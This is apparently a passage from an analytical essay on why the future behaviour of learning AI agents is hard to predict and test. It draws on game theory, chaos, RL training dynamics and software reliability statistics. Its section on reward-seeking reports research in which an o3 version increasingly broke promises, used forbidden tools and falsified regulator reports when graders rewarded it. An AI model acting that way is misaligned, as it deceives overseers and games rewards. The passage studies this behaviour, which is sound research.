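Further learning doesn't necessarily make the prediction wrong. If the observer has ruled out an action, some other action is better in every world model that fits the training data. As long as what the agent learns is true and it doesn't forget what it knew, its new world model will still fit those data, so it will still avoid the action. It will avoid the action even if it acquires a new tool, because the better action is still available. But the observer can't tell whether the agent will prefer using the new tool to both actions, so a strongly predictable agent may become only weakly predictable. If learning changes the agent's goal or makes it forget, even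 actions the observer had ruled out become possible again.

An observer who couldn't rule out either action at first may be able to once the AI has learned more. Suppose that with the second drug, A actually cures 60% of patients and B cures 80%. An AI that experiments enough will find this out and choose B, and doctors could predict that by running their own trial of the two treatments. But an AI that starts with model 2 expects A to cure 80% and B only 40%. It gives everyone A and sees 60% recover, which is fewer than it expected but still more than it expects from B, so it may never discover that B is better unless it experiments.

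One could also describe learning without changing the world model. *Math for AI safety* notes that an agent can treat unknown facts about how the world works as another hidden variable, so that learning only updates its beliefs about that variable. This makes the mathematics tidier, but as with the button agent, its later choices still depend on observations that haven't happened yet.

A language model's beliefs can change during a single task, even when its weights are frozen. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the model's reasoning. A decision was usually easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

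### What looking inside the agent could add

To predict the medical AI, an observer needs to know what it expects to happen to types 2, 3 and 5 when their blood pressure changes. Training behaviour can't reveal this, but the AI's internal workings might. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that this approach can work. It tests ways of predicting whether language models will answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to build the predictors, in tasks that include manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. The best predictors used internal variables that play a causal role in producing the answer, and did better than predictors based on features chosen without regard to cause. But predicting whether an answer will be right is easier to define than predicting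 which action an agent will prefer, and reading a whole world model out of a network would be a much larger task.

Asking the agent what it will do takes less work than inferring it from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues leave this method out of their analysis because an AI's statements may not match its later actions. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, however, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This result is encouraging for ordinary questions, but it is not evidence about an agent that has a reason to mislead.

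Someone with a copy of the medical AI could also give it the records of patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. This test requires no theory of the AI's beliefs and would distinguish model 1 from model 2. But it works only for situations that someone has thought of trying, and only while the original agent remains like the copy and behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

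## Whether the course of learning can be forecast

Once the medical AI has learned something that its copy hasn't, a forecaster has to predict the learning itself. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) defines plasticity as how fast a model learns from further training, and points out that ordinary evaluations don't measure it. Two models with the same scores today may therefore have very different scores after the next round of training. In the paper's experiment, two copies of one model received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. This difference changed how fast they later learned a new task.

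Knowing exactly what an agent will experience isn't enough to forecast how it will change. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the language model OLMo-2, saved at different points in its training, changed in different ways even though both were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards.

### When a prediction changes the player

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proved that some learners can never predict each other, however long they play. The game is matching pennies, in which Ann and Ben each put down a coin every day. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If each win is worth one dollar, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone) is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. In that equilibrium,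 Ann can predict Ben's strategy perfectly even though she can't predict which side of the coin he will choose.

Foster and Young then replace the dollar with prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, a different one for each combination of coins. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize, and they learn only by watching each other play. Ann "learns to predict" if the average squared difference between the probability she gives to heads and the probability Ben is using shrinks to zero. She may still make bad forecasts, as long as they become increasingly rare.

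For players who care only about today's prize, the proof starts by assuming that both forecast well:

1. If Ann were certain to play heads, Ben would foresee it and play tails. Ann would foresee that and play tails herself. So both players must be choosing at random.
2. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.
3. That requires an exact coincidence between the player's tastes and the player's forecast, which has probability zero.

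To see why the coincidence has to be exact, suppose Ben values a win with tails at 1.1, a win with heads at 1 and any loss at −1. Let q be the probability he gives to Ann playing heads. Tails is worth 1.1q − (1 − q) to him and heads is worth (1 − q) − q. These are equal only when q is 2/4.1, or about 0.488. If q is 0.49, tails is worth 0.009 more than heads, and a perfectly rational Ben is certain to play tails.

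After ten days there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records of play, so Ben can have at most about a million different forecasts on day 11. His tastes come from a continuous range, so the chance that they exactly fit any of those forecasts is zero. The same is true on every later day. So in almost every round, at least one player gives a real chance to a move that the other certainly won't make.

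Patient players are harder to analyze because they might follow a long pattern without ever choosing at random. Foster and Young rule this out using the fact that one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. If both players forecast well for a long stretch, their expected gains must nearly cancel out. Each can guarantee about zero by tossing a coin every day, so neither will accept much less, and both must expect roughly zero. But if one player's next move were almost certain, the other could expect a clear gain. Both must therefore choose at random for many days in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero.

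The theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of moves in which the players' interests are opposed and every equilibrium uses every move. It assumes that the players are perfectly rational and that payoffs are slightly uncertain. It shows that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever beliefs the players start with. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls this an uncertainty principle and explains that "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned".

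Most replies to the theorem relax one of its conditions. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. John Nachbar objected that this is hard to arrange. Suppose Ann and Ben both start by believing that the other tosses a coin with some unknown bias. Their best response is almost always a definite move, so neither behaves in a way the other thought possible. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a very large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. But to get close to equilibrium, they still needed players who act on a randomly chosen hypothesis instead of on the average of all their hypotheses.

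Giving up perfect rationality has a similar effect. If Ben ignores differences smaller than 0.01, he can toss a coin when the forecast is 0.49, and step 2 of the proof fails. Foster and Young themselves showed in 2003 that almost rational players can come close to equilibrium most of the time by testing a hypothesis about the opponent and replacing it when it fails. Since no real agent is perfectly rational, the 2001 theorem is weak evidence about what people can predict in practice, and it remains useful mainly for what it shows about the feedback between forecasts and actions.

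An observer who only watches doesn't affect how the players behave. If Ann and Ben each assume that the other will keep playing heads as often as before, their long-run frequencies approach an equilibrium. An outsider could then predict how often heads will come up, even while the players keep mispredicting each other. A developer who uses forecasts to decide what to reward or block is more like a player, because those decisions can change what the agent does. If the agent gains from being mispredicted, acting on a forecast can give it a reason to behave differently. But if two drivers want to avoid a collision, and one correctly forecasts which side the other will take, acting on that forecast gives the other driver a reason to keep to that side.

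### Small differences that grow

Learning can also be hard to predict when everyone follows a simple, known rule. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied two players who learn rock, paper, scissors by using a move more often when it does better than their average. If x is the share of the time a player uses a move, then

rate of change of x = x × (the move's expected score − the player's average score).

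This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. If a player uses rock 20% of the time and rock scores 0.5 points above average, its share grows at a rate of 10 percentage points per unit of time.

When a tie is worth nothing, the players' habits cycle regularly. Sato and colleagues made each tie give a little to one player and take the same amount from the other. Learning was still regular from some starting points but chaotic from others, meaning that two almost identical starts led to very different habits later.

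Chaos limits how much a forecaster gains from better measurements. Suppose two runs start one part in a million apart and the difference doubles every 100 rounds. After 2,000 rounds, it is about as large as the habits themselves. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 1,000 rounds. Long-run averages are much easier to predict, because each player uses each move about a third of the time even when the learning is chaotic.

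To see how common chaotic learning is, Tobias Galla and Farmer (2013) generated random games with 50 moves for each player and let the players learn from how well each move had done. When players forgot old results quickly, learning settled on the same outcome wherever it started. When they had long memories and similar interests, it settled on one of many outcomes, depending on where it started. When they had long memories and opposed interests, learning was chaotic over a large range of settings, and sometimes so complicated that it was in effect random. James Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

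These results are about random games, so we can't infer from them how often chaos occurs in the games people care about. They also depend on several agents learning at once. A single learner with a fixed reward can't return to an earlier strategy if every small step improves its expected reward, because the earlier strategy had a lower expected reward. Where it ends up may still depend on where it starts.

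That protection disappears if the reward changes along with the learner. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, score its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained it on those scores. All 60 runs, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the score, began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. The trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and some praised the Communist Party or produced strings of hyphenated words.

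Zhong calls this a toy project, and the random choice of words in each answer makes runs differ even without chaos. But the project shows how far apart runs can end up when nothing outside the model sets what counts as good. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi describe a similar difficulty in groups of learning agents, where randomness makes individual runs hard to compare. Researchers often use replicator equations to average out the randomness and show the overall trend.

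### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes are hard to forecast even when nothing about them is random or unknown. The last digit of 7ⁿ is easy to forecast because it repeats the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, so we can tell that 7¹⁰⁰⁰ ends in 1 without doing a thousand multiplications. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many processes have no such shortcut, and called them computationally irreducible. His best-known example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram conjectured that nobody can find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps with much less work than computing all the steps.

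Someone with a faster computer can still forecast an irreducible process. If a training run takes 30 days, a forecaster with the same data and a machine ten times as fast can get the answer in three. For an agent already in use, the main problem is that most of the data it will learn from don't exist yet.

Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Hector Zenil (2018) studied open-ended evolution in systems that follow a computable rule and repeatedly produce states well adapted to their surroundings. They called such a system strongly open-ended if the complexity of those states keeps growing without falling back, using measures of complexity that give random noise a low score. They proved the stronger result that no algorithm can work out in advance when a strongly open-ended system will reach its adapted states.

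The rough reason is that a computable system's rule, starting state and number of steps are enough to reconstruct any later state. Writing the number of the millionth step takes only about 20 binary digits. An algorithm that listed the times of the adapted states would allow an even shorter description of each state, and states with such short descriptions can't keep getting more complex in the required way.

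Anyone who knows the rule and the starting state can still predict the system's next thousand steps by running it for that long. A problem is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every case of it correctly, and the cases here have no time limit. Rice's theorem, which concerns the behaviour of computer programs in general, has the same limitation. A company that wants to know whether its agent will delete any backups in the next six months is asking a question with a time limit.

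Finite questions can still take far too much computation to answer, but this is the ordinary problem of bounded lookahead and does not depend on undecidability. The result also uses a narrower notion of open-endedness than that of Hughes and colleagues, whose definition includes even the coin-tossing walker.

### Predicting which behaviours training will strengthen

Researchers have begun to forecast which behaviours will spread during reinforcement learning, much as a biologist can often predict that a gene will spread through a population without knowing which animals will carry it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A behaviour should therefore spread if answers that show it score better than answers that don't.

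*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this idea to predict the results of reinforcement learning from measurements made before it starts. For each batch of training data, the report gives the change in the model's tendency towards a behaviour as

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is how common the behaviour already is, Ā is its average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant that depends on how the developers train the model. The developers estimated the constant from a single run. With it, they predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. This means that the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. A related equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

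This is good evidence that some of the course of learning is predictable, but the forecaster has to know which behaviour to measure and be able to find it in the original model. If two behaviours have the same advantage and one appears in 30% of answers and the other in 1%, training reinforces the first 30 times as strongly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". A behaviour that appears in one answer in 100,000 will probably be absent from a sample of 1,000, so the forecast will leave it out. Usually that won't matter, because training reinforces such a rare behaviour very weakly, but it might if the developers later add tasks on which the behaviour is rewarded more often.

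Forecasters can also extrapolate from changes in the model's weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the useful change lies along one direction in each table of weights, and that the model moves along it at a nearly constant rate. If it has moved 2 units after 100 steps and 4 after 200, it should have moved about 20 after 1,000. The researchers estimated the final weights from an early part of training, which let them finish training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. They first tested 8 models and 7 training algorithms, and the version Yuchen (2026) presented at a conference covers 13 models and 10 algorithms.

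Those tests measured reasoning, and a model with the right score may have picked up habits that the score doesn't show. In principle, though, people could check the estimated future model for such habits before they finish training the real one.

### How reward-seeking grew during one run

Reward-seeking is one habit that a score can hide. A model seeks reward to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader wants. When the grader and the developers want the same thing, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes.

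They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and the users prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy does.

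A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the users has a negative gap. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because a capable model may suspect a test. The documents also have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it.

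To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, each model showed a gap in favour of the party it had been trained to please. They also measured a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

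They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

The clearest example involves lying. The model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

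| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise. Late in training, it multiplied them by about 68. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar change in a second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

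This is strong evidence of a change in what the model responds to, but the early version's figures are harder to interpret. Both sets of documents made it break promises far less often than usual, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The size of the trend also varied between evaluations. The researchers measured the rise after it had happened, in one run, so their data can't show how steep it would be in another.

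To forecast the rise in a new run, we need to know what causes it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training methods. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

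Suppose, for example, that a training run has 10,000 steps, and that each step on which a behaviour is rewarded raises its odds by 0.1%. With only one environment, a trick that works there and a habit of seeking reward are both rewarded on every step, so whichever was more common at the start remains more common. With 100 environments, each trick works in only one of them, so it is rewarded on only 100 steps and its odds rise by about 10%. Seeking reward is still rewarded on all 10,000 steps, and its odds rise about 22,000-fold. It could therefore start out thousands of times rarer than the tricks and still become more common than them.

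*Physics of RL* found the same effect in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over, and this threshold was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. If real training behaved this way, developers could use smaller runs to estimate how much variety would let reward-seeking take over. But the toy model assumes that reward-seeking works equally well everywhere, and a real model may be good at guessing what one grader rewards but bad at guessing what another rewards.

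This kind of research is partly a response to the limits of testing. Apollo Research, which had specialised in testing models for deceptive behaviour, made such tests its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

Forecasts of how training on one trait changes others are still poor. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, reports a contest based on an experiment with 24 behavioural tendencies. The organisers trained models to have more or less of each tendency and measured the effect on all 24. Contestants predicted the results in advance and were scored on the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. The best possible score was about 0.85, and guessing would have scored about 0. If blank predictions count as "no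 change", the best entry, which used ideas from human psychology, scored 0.30, and the worst scored 0.19.

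## What a finite number of tests can establish

Developers who can't forecast how an agent will learn can still test the agent they have now. How much they can conclude if every test goes well depends on what else they know about the system, such as how much memory it has. Without such knowledge, no number of tests can settle how it will behave.

### Another machine that passes the same tests

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied black-box machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, a machine receives an input, gives an output and moves to a new state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in some other one.

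To see the idea of the proof, suppose the longest test has 50 inputs. A second machine could copy the first but also count its inputs, and give a wrong output at the 51st. No test got that far, so the results fit both machines. A test with 51 inputs would expose the second machine, but not a third one whose first wrong output comes at the 52nd.

A machine can also differ on a sequence that is no longer than the tests. For example, a combination lock that receives k binary digits might behave normally on all but one of the 2ᵏ possible sequences. With 20 digits, someone who tries 10,000 of the 1,048,576 sequences at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the right one. At a million sequences per second, trying them all takes about one second for 20 digits, 13 days for 40 digits and 36,500 years for 60 digits.

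Moore's result is about black boxes. Someone who could open the lock and read the combination wouldn't need the tests.

### Complete sets of tests

Testing can be conclusive if the testers know an upper limit on the machine's number of states. A set of tests is complete for a class of machines if every machine in the class that differs from the specification fails at least one test. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) notes that no finite set is complete for all machines. But in the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently showed how to construct a complete set for machines with at most a given number of states.

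The simplest case is a specification with one state and one output, "normal". Suppose the black box has at most k states. If it can ever give a different output, some sequence of at most k inputs will produce one. The shortest such sequence never passes through the same state twice, because otherwise the testers could shorten it by leaving out the inputs between the two visits. So they only need to try every sequence of k inputs. With two possible inputs, that means 2ᵏ tests.

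The testers have to try every sequence, because the black box might be a lock that opens only on the one they skip. A lock with k digits needs only k states, since it only has to store how many correct digits it has received so far.

For larger specifications, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests in Vasilevskii and Chow's method as roughly

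s² × iᵉ⁺¹,

where s is the number of states in the specification, i is the number of possible inputs, and e is the number of extra states that the black box may have. With ten states and five inputs, the formula gives 500 tests for no extra states, about 1.6 million for five and 4.9 billion for ten. Later methods need fewer tests, but they can't avoid the exponential growth.

Ten extra states is a very small allowance. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. A black box with ten such variables may have 1,024 states, and checking it against even the one-state specification would then take 2¹⁰²⁴ tests, a number with 309 digits.

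Once testers have chosen their tests, they can also calculate a number of states at which those tests are no longer complete. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives a formula for this number. In its example, the specification has two states and the tests are the input sequences 0000 and 100. These tests are complete if the black box has at most two states. The formula shows that they are incomplete if it may have up to eight, and the paper constructs a faulty machine with only four states that passes both tests.

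*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* proposes assuming instead that testers can reach every state of the black box by a known sequence of inputs followed by a few arbitrary ones. The black box can then have far more extra states, and some of the standard test sets remain complete. But this assumption rules out a long combination lock, since the last states of a 20-digit lock can be reached only by entering many correct digits. Testers therefore need some reason to believe that the black box contains no such lock.

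A learning agent whose memory can grow has no upper limit on the number of states it can have. Every real computer has finite memory, but even one kilobyte allows 2⁸¹⁹² states. Black-box tests can't establish that such an agent never fails, so the practical question is how rare its failures are.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this probability to 5%:

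(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, so an agent that passed them all could still fail about 300 of its next 100,000 tasks.

The limit of 3/n means that if the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would have been less than 5%. It isn't an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower or even zero. It also doesn't mean that the rate is below 3/n with 95% probability, since that would depend on what the testers believed beforehand.

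The same reasoning works for failures per hour. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which is 5% when λ is about 3/t. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

This claim is a real requirement from civil aviation, and probably the most frequently quoted one for critical computers, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They don't think it's unreasonable, because it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

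### Can repairs or backups shorten the tests?

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered several ways around this problem. They used a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means about one failure in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

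Developers usually fix the bugs they find, so they could try to extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug, 0.26% after three and 0.077% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For six programs from the same experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

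Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each later bug therefore tends to take longer to find, and fixing it prevents fewer failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm the independence without the same enormous amount of testing. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers would probably not see it happen in 100 years.

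An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson also gives direct evidence against independence. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Littlewood and Strigini's explanation, some inputs are difficult for everyone, so one version's failure is a sign that another may fail too.

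Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month in use, and testers can run one every tenth of a second, they can expect to reach the required number in 16 days. The difficulty of testing therefore depends on how many decisions the system makes as well as how reliable it has to be.

### What a long clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask directly how likely a system is to keep working. The answer requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the tests. They began with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, to represent an observer who knows nothing.

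Let t₀ be the number of hours that the system has run without failing. A system with failure rate λ had a chance of e^(−λt₀) of producing that record, so the observer now gives each rate a weight in proportion to this. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates gives

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a clean record of any length supports only even odds of an equally long clean future. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give a 91% chance to another 100 hours without one, 50% to another 1,000, and only one in a million to another billion.

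Choosing a different prior to represent ignorance changes these figures only slightly. Statisticians often use one that gives more weight to low rates, in proportion to 1/√λ. The probability is then the square root of the previous one, and the odds are even for a future three times as long as the record, which still doesn't help someone who needs assurance about a future a million times as long.

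The observer can do much better with good reasons for confidence before the tests. In one version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence works exactly like extra hours without a failure. If it's worth b hours, the formula becomes

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

An observer who starts with evidence equivalent to a million hours without failure, and then sees no failures in 1,000 hours of testing, gives even odds that the next 1,001,000 hours will also pass without failure. Almost all of that confidence was there before the tests, so an observer can reach such a claim with a feasible test only by, in effect, already believing it.

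### Where stronger prior evidence could come from

A developer's record is an obvious source of evidence, but it is usually short. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is about 92%. This holds only if the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity between programs.

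Engineers can have better evidence in advance about a bridge than about a program, because they can make the bridge stronger than it needs to be. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will almost certainly hold 50. Software tests don't give this kind of assurance, because a program can work on one input and fail on another that looks almost the same.

A mathematical proof can establish far more than tests can. But it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

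In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the debate and put more emphasis on the probability that a program has no faults at all. Proofs and careful design are evidence that a program has no faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. The probability of having no faults can also support much longer forecasts. If an observer has good reason to be 90% sure that a program has no faults, the chance that it runs without failure is at least 90%, whether for a thousand hours or a billion.

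Tests can add a lot or very little, depending on how often a faulty program would fail. Suppose the probability that a program is perfect is 90% before testing, and a faulty one would fail once in 100 hours on average. Running it for 1,000 hours without a failure raises that probability to more than 99.999%. But if a faulty program would fail only once in a million hours, the same test raises it to just 90.01%.

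This is a good reply to the claim that tests can never support high confidence, but it applies only to systems that might be perfect. Nobody thinks a large language model answers every question correctly, but a small program that stops an agent from deleting backups might have no faults, as long as the agent can't change it.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions the requirement for ultra-reliable software. A software failure doesn't always cause an accident, because a pilot or another system may prevent it, and developers can repair a fault after it first appears. If only one failure in 100 leads to an accident, the software's failure rate can be 100 times the acceptable accident rate. The argument seems right for many systems, but it assumes that people notice failures in time and that repairs don't introduce new faults.

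Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the reliability testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can afford, rejecting a common reading of their first paper that the limit is fixed. By 2011, computers were cheap enough for testers to run far longer tests in simulation. As tests get longer, doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the answers matter more. If the checker misses half of all failures, n trials with no detected failures support only an upper limit of 6/n on the probability of failure.

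### Asking the same question again

Besides a reliable checker, the rule of three needs independent trials, the same conditions in testing as in use, and a system that doesn't change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows with a set of elementary questions that even a frozen language model's trials can fail to be independent.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different picture layout. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which requires 16 correct answers. The third column below shows how often that would happen if every answer were an independent trial with the model's average success rate.

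| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct, if independent | All 16 correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues emphasise that models succeed consistently far less often than they succeed on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 percentage points on a single try, but by 29 points when all 16 answers must be correct. Nearly all the models got at least one answer right in practically every family, so they rarely lack the ability altogether.

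But the models were also much more consistent than they would be if each attempt were independent, because their failures cluster on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly four times out of four, and a 97.9% chance of doing so at least once in four tries. These figures are so close because it got most questions right every time and about 2% of them wrong nearly every time. The testers therefore learned almost nothing new by asking it the same question again.

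Changing the question was much more informative. Among the 12 best models, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other three in its family. When one of these models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one of the four questions.

Repeating questions can make the rule of three give too low a limit on the failure rate. If testers put 500 questions to an agent six times each and see no failures, they might count 3,000 trials and claim a limit of 0.1%. But if the repeats add no information, they have only 500 trials, and the limit is 0.6%. They would have learned more from 3,000 different questions.

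Different models also tend to fail on the same questions, much like Knight and Leveson's programs. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the models made very few mistakes on the other three. Using a second model to check the first therefore catches fewer errors than the second model's own error rate suggests.

Testers can't decide which questions to leave out based on which ones seem easy to them. Across 19 types of question, the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction questions, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects in pictures.

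The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the exam's preparation. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after that, so the questions weren't chosen to defeat those models in particular, but the exam still concentrates on weak spots. The people who tried the original question in each family got 91% right, on a single attempt and without tools.

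Reliability can also change without any learning, so a limit measured at one setting may not hold at another. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning before answering, its rate of consistent success fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

### Which assumptions continued learning breaks

Continued learning breaks the assumption that the system doesn't change. Suppose an agent's failure probability is one in 10 million on its first task and rises by the same amount with every task as it learns. It has a 64% chance of completing its first 3,000 tasks without a failure. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. That limit is correct at that point, when the true rate is 0.03%, but by the 100,000th task the rate is 1%, ten times the limit.

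Learning during testing also makes the tests depend on each other. If an agent remembers its first test, it may handle the second one differently. Testers can prevent this by restoring a saved copy of the agent before each test, but then the results apply only to that copy.

The conditions may change too, since a coding agent that gets better will probably receive harder tasks. On those tasks, even an unchanged agent could fail more often than it did in the tests.

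Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability that changes with time, though only in a footnote. Testers would have to put the system into a state it might have reached after each length of time and test it there. For a learning agent, they would first have to predict those future states, which the tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

The rule of three still applies if each agent's whole working life counts as one trial. A company could start 300 copies of an agent, let each one learn separately for six months, and check whether any of them deletes a backup. If none does, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a deletion is 1% per six-month life. The agent can change by any amount during a trial, because the claim is about the whole process of learning.

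This test takes 150 years of agent time to support a fairly weak claim, and the copies would need experiences like those the real agent will have. The result also doesn't cover the seventh month or anything later. But it does show that agents that keep learning can be tested statistically, although each trial takes longer and far fewer trials are practical.

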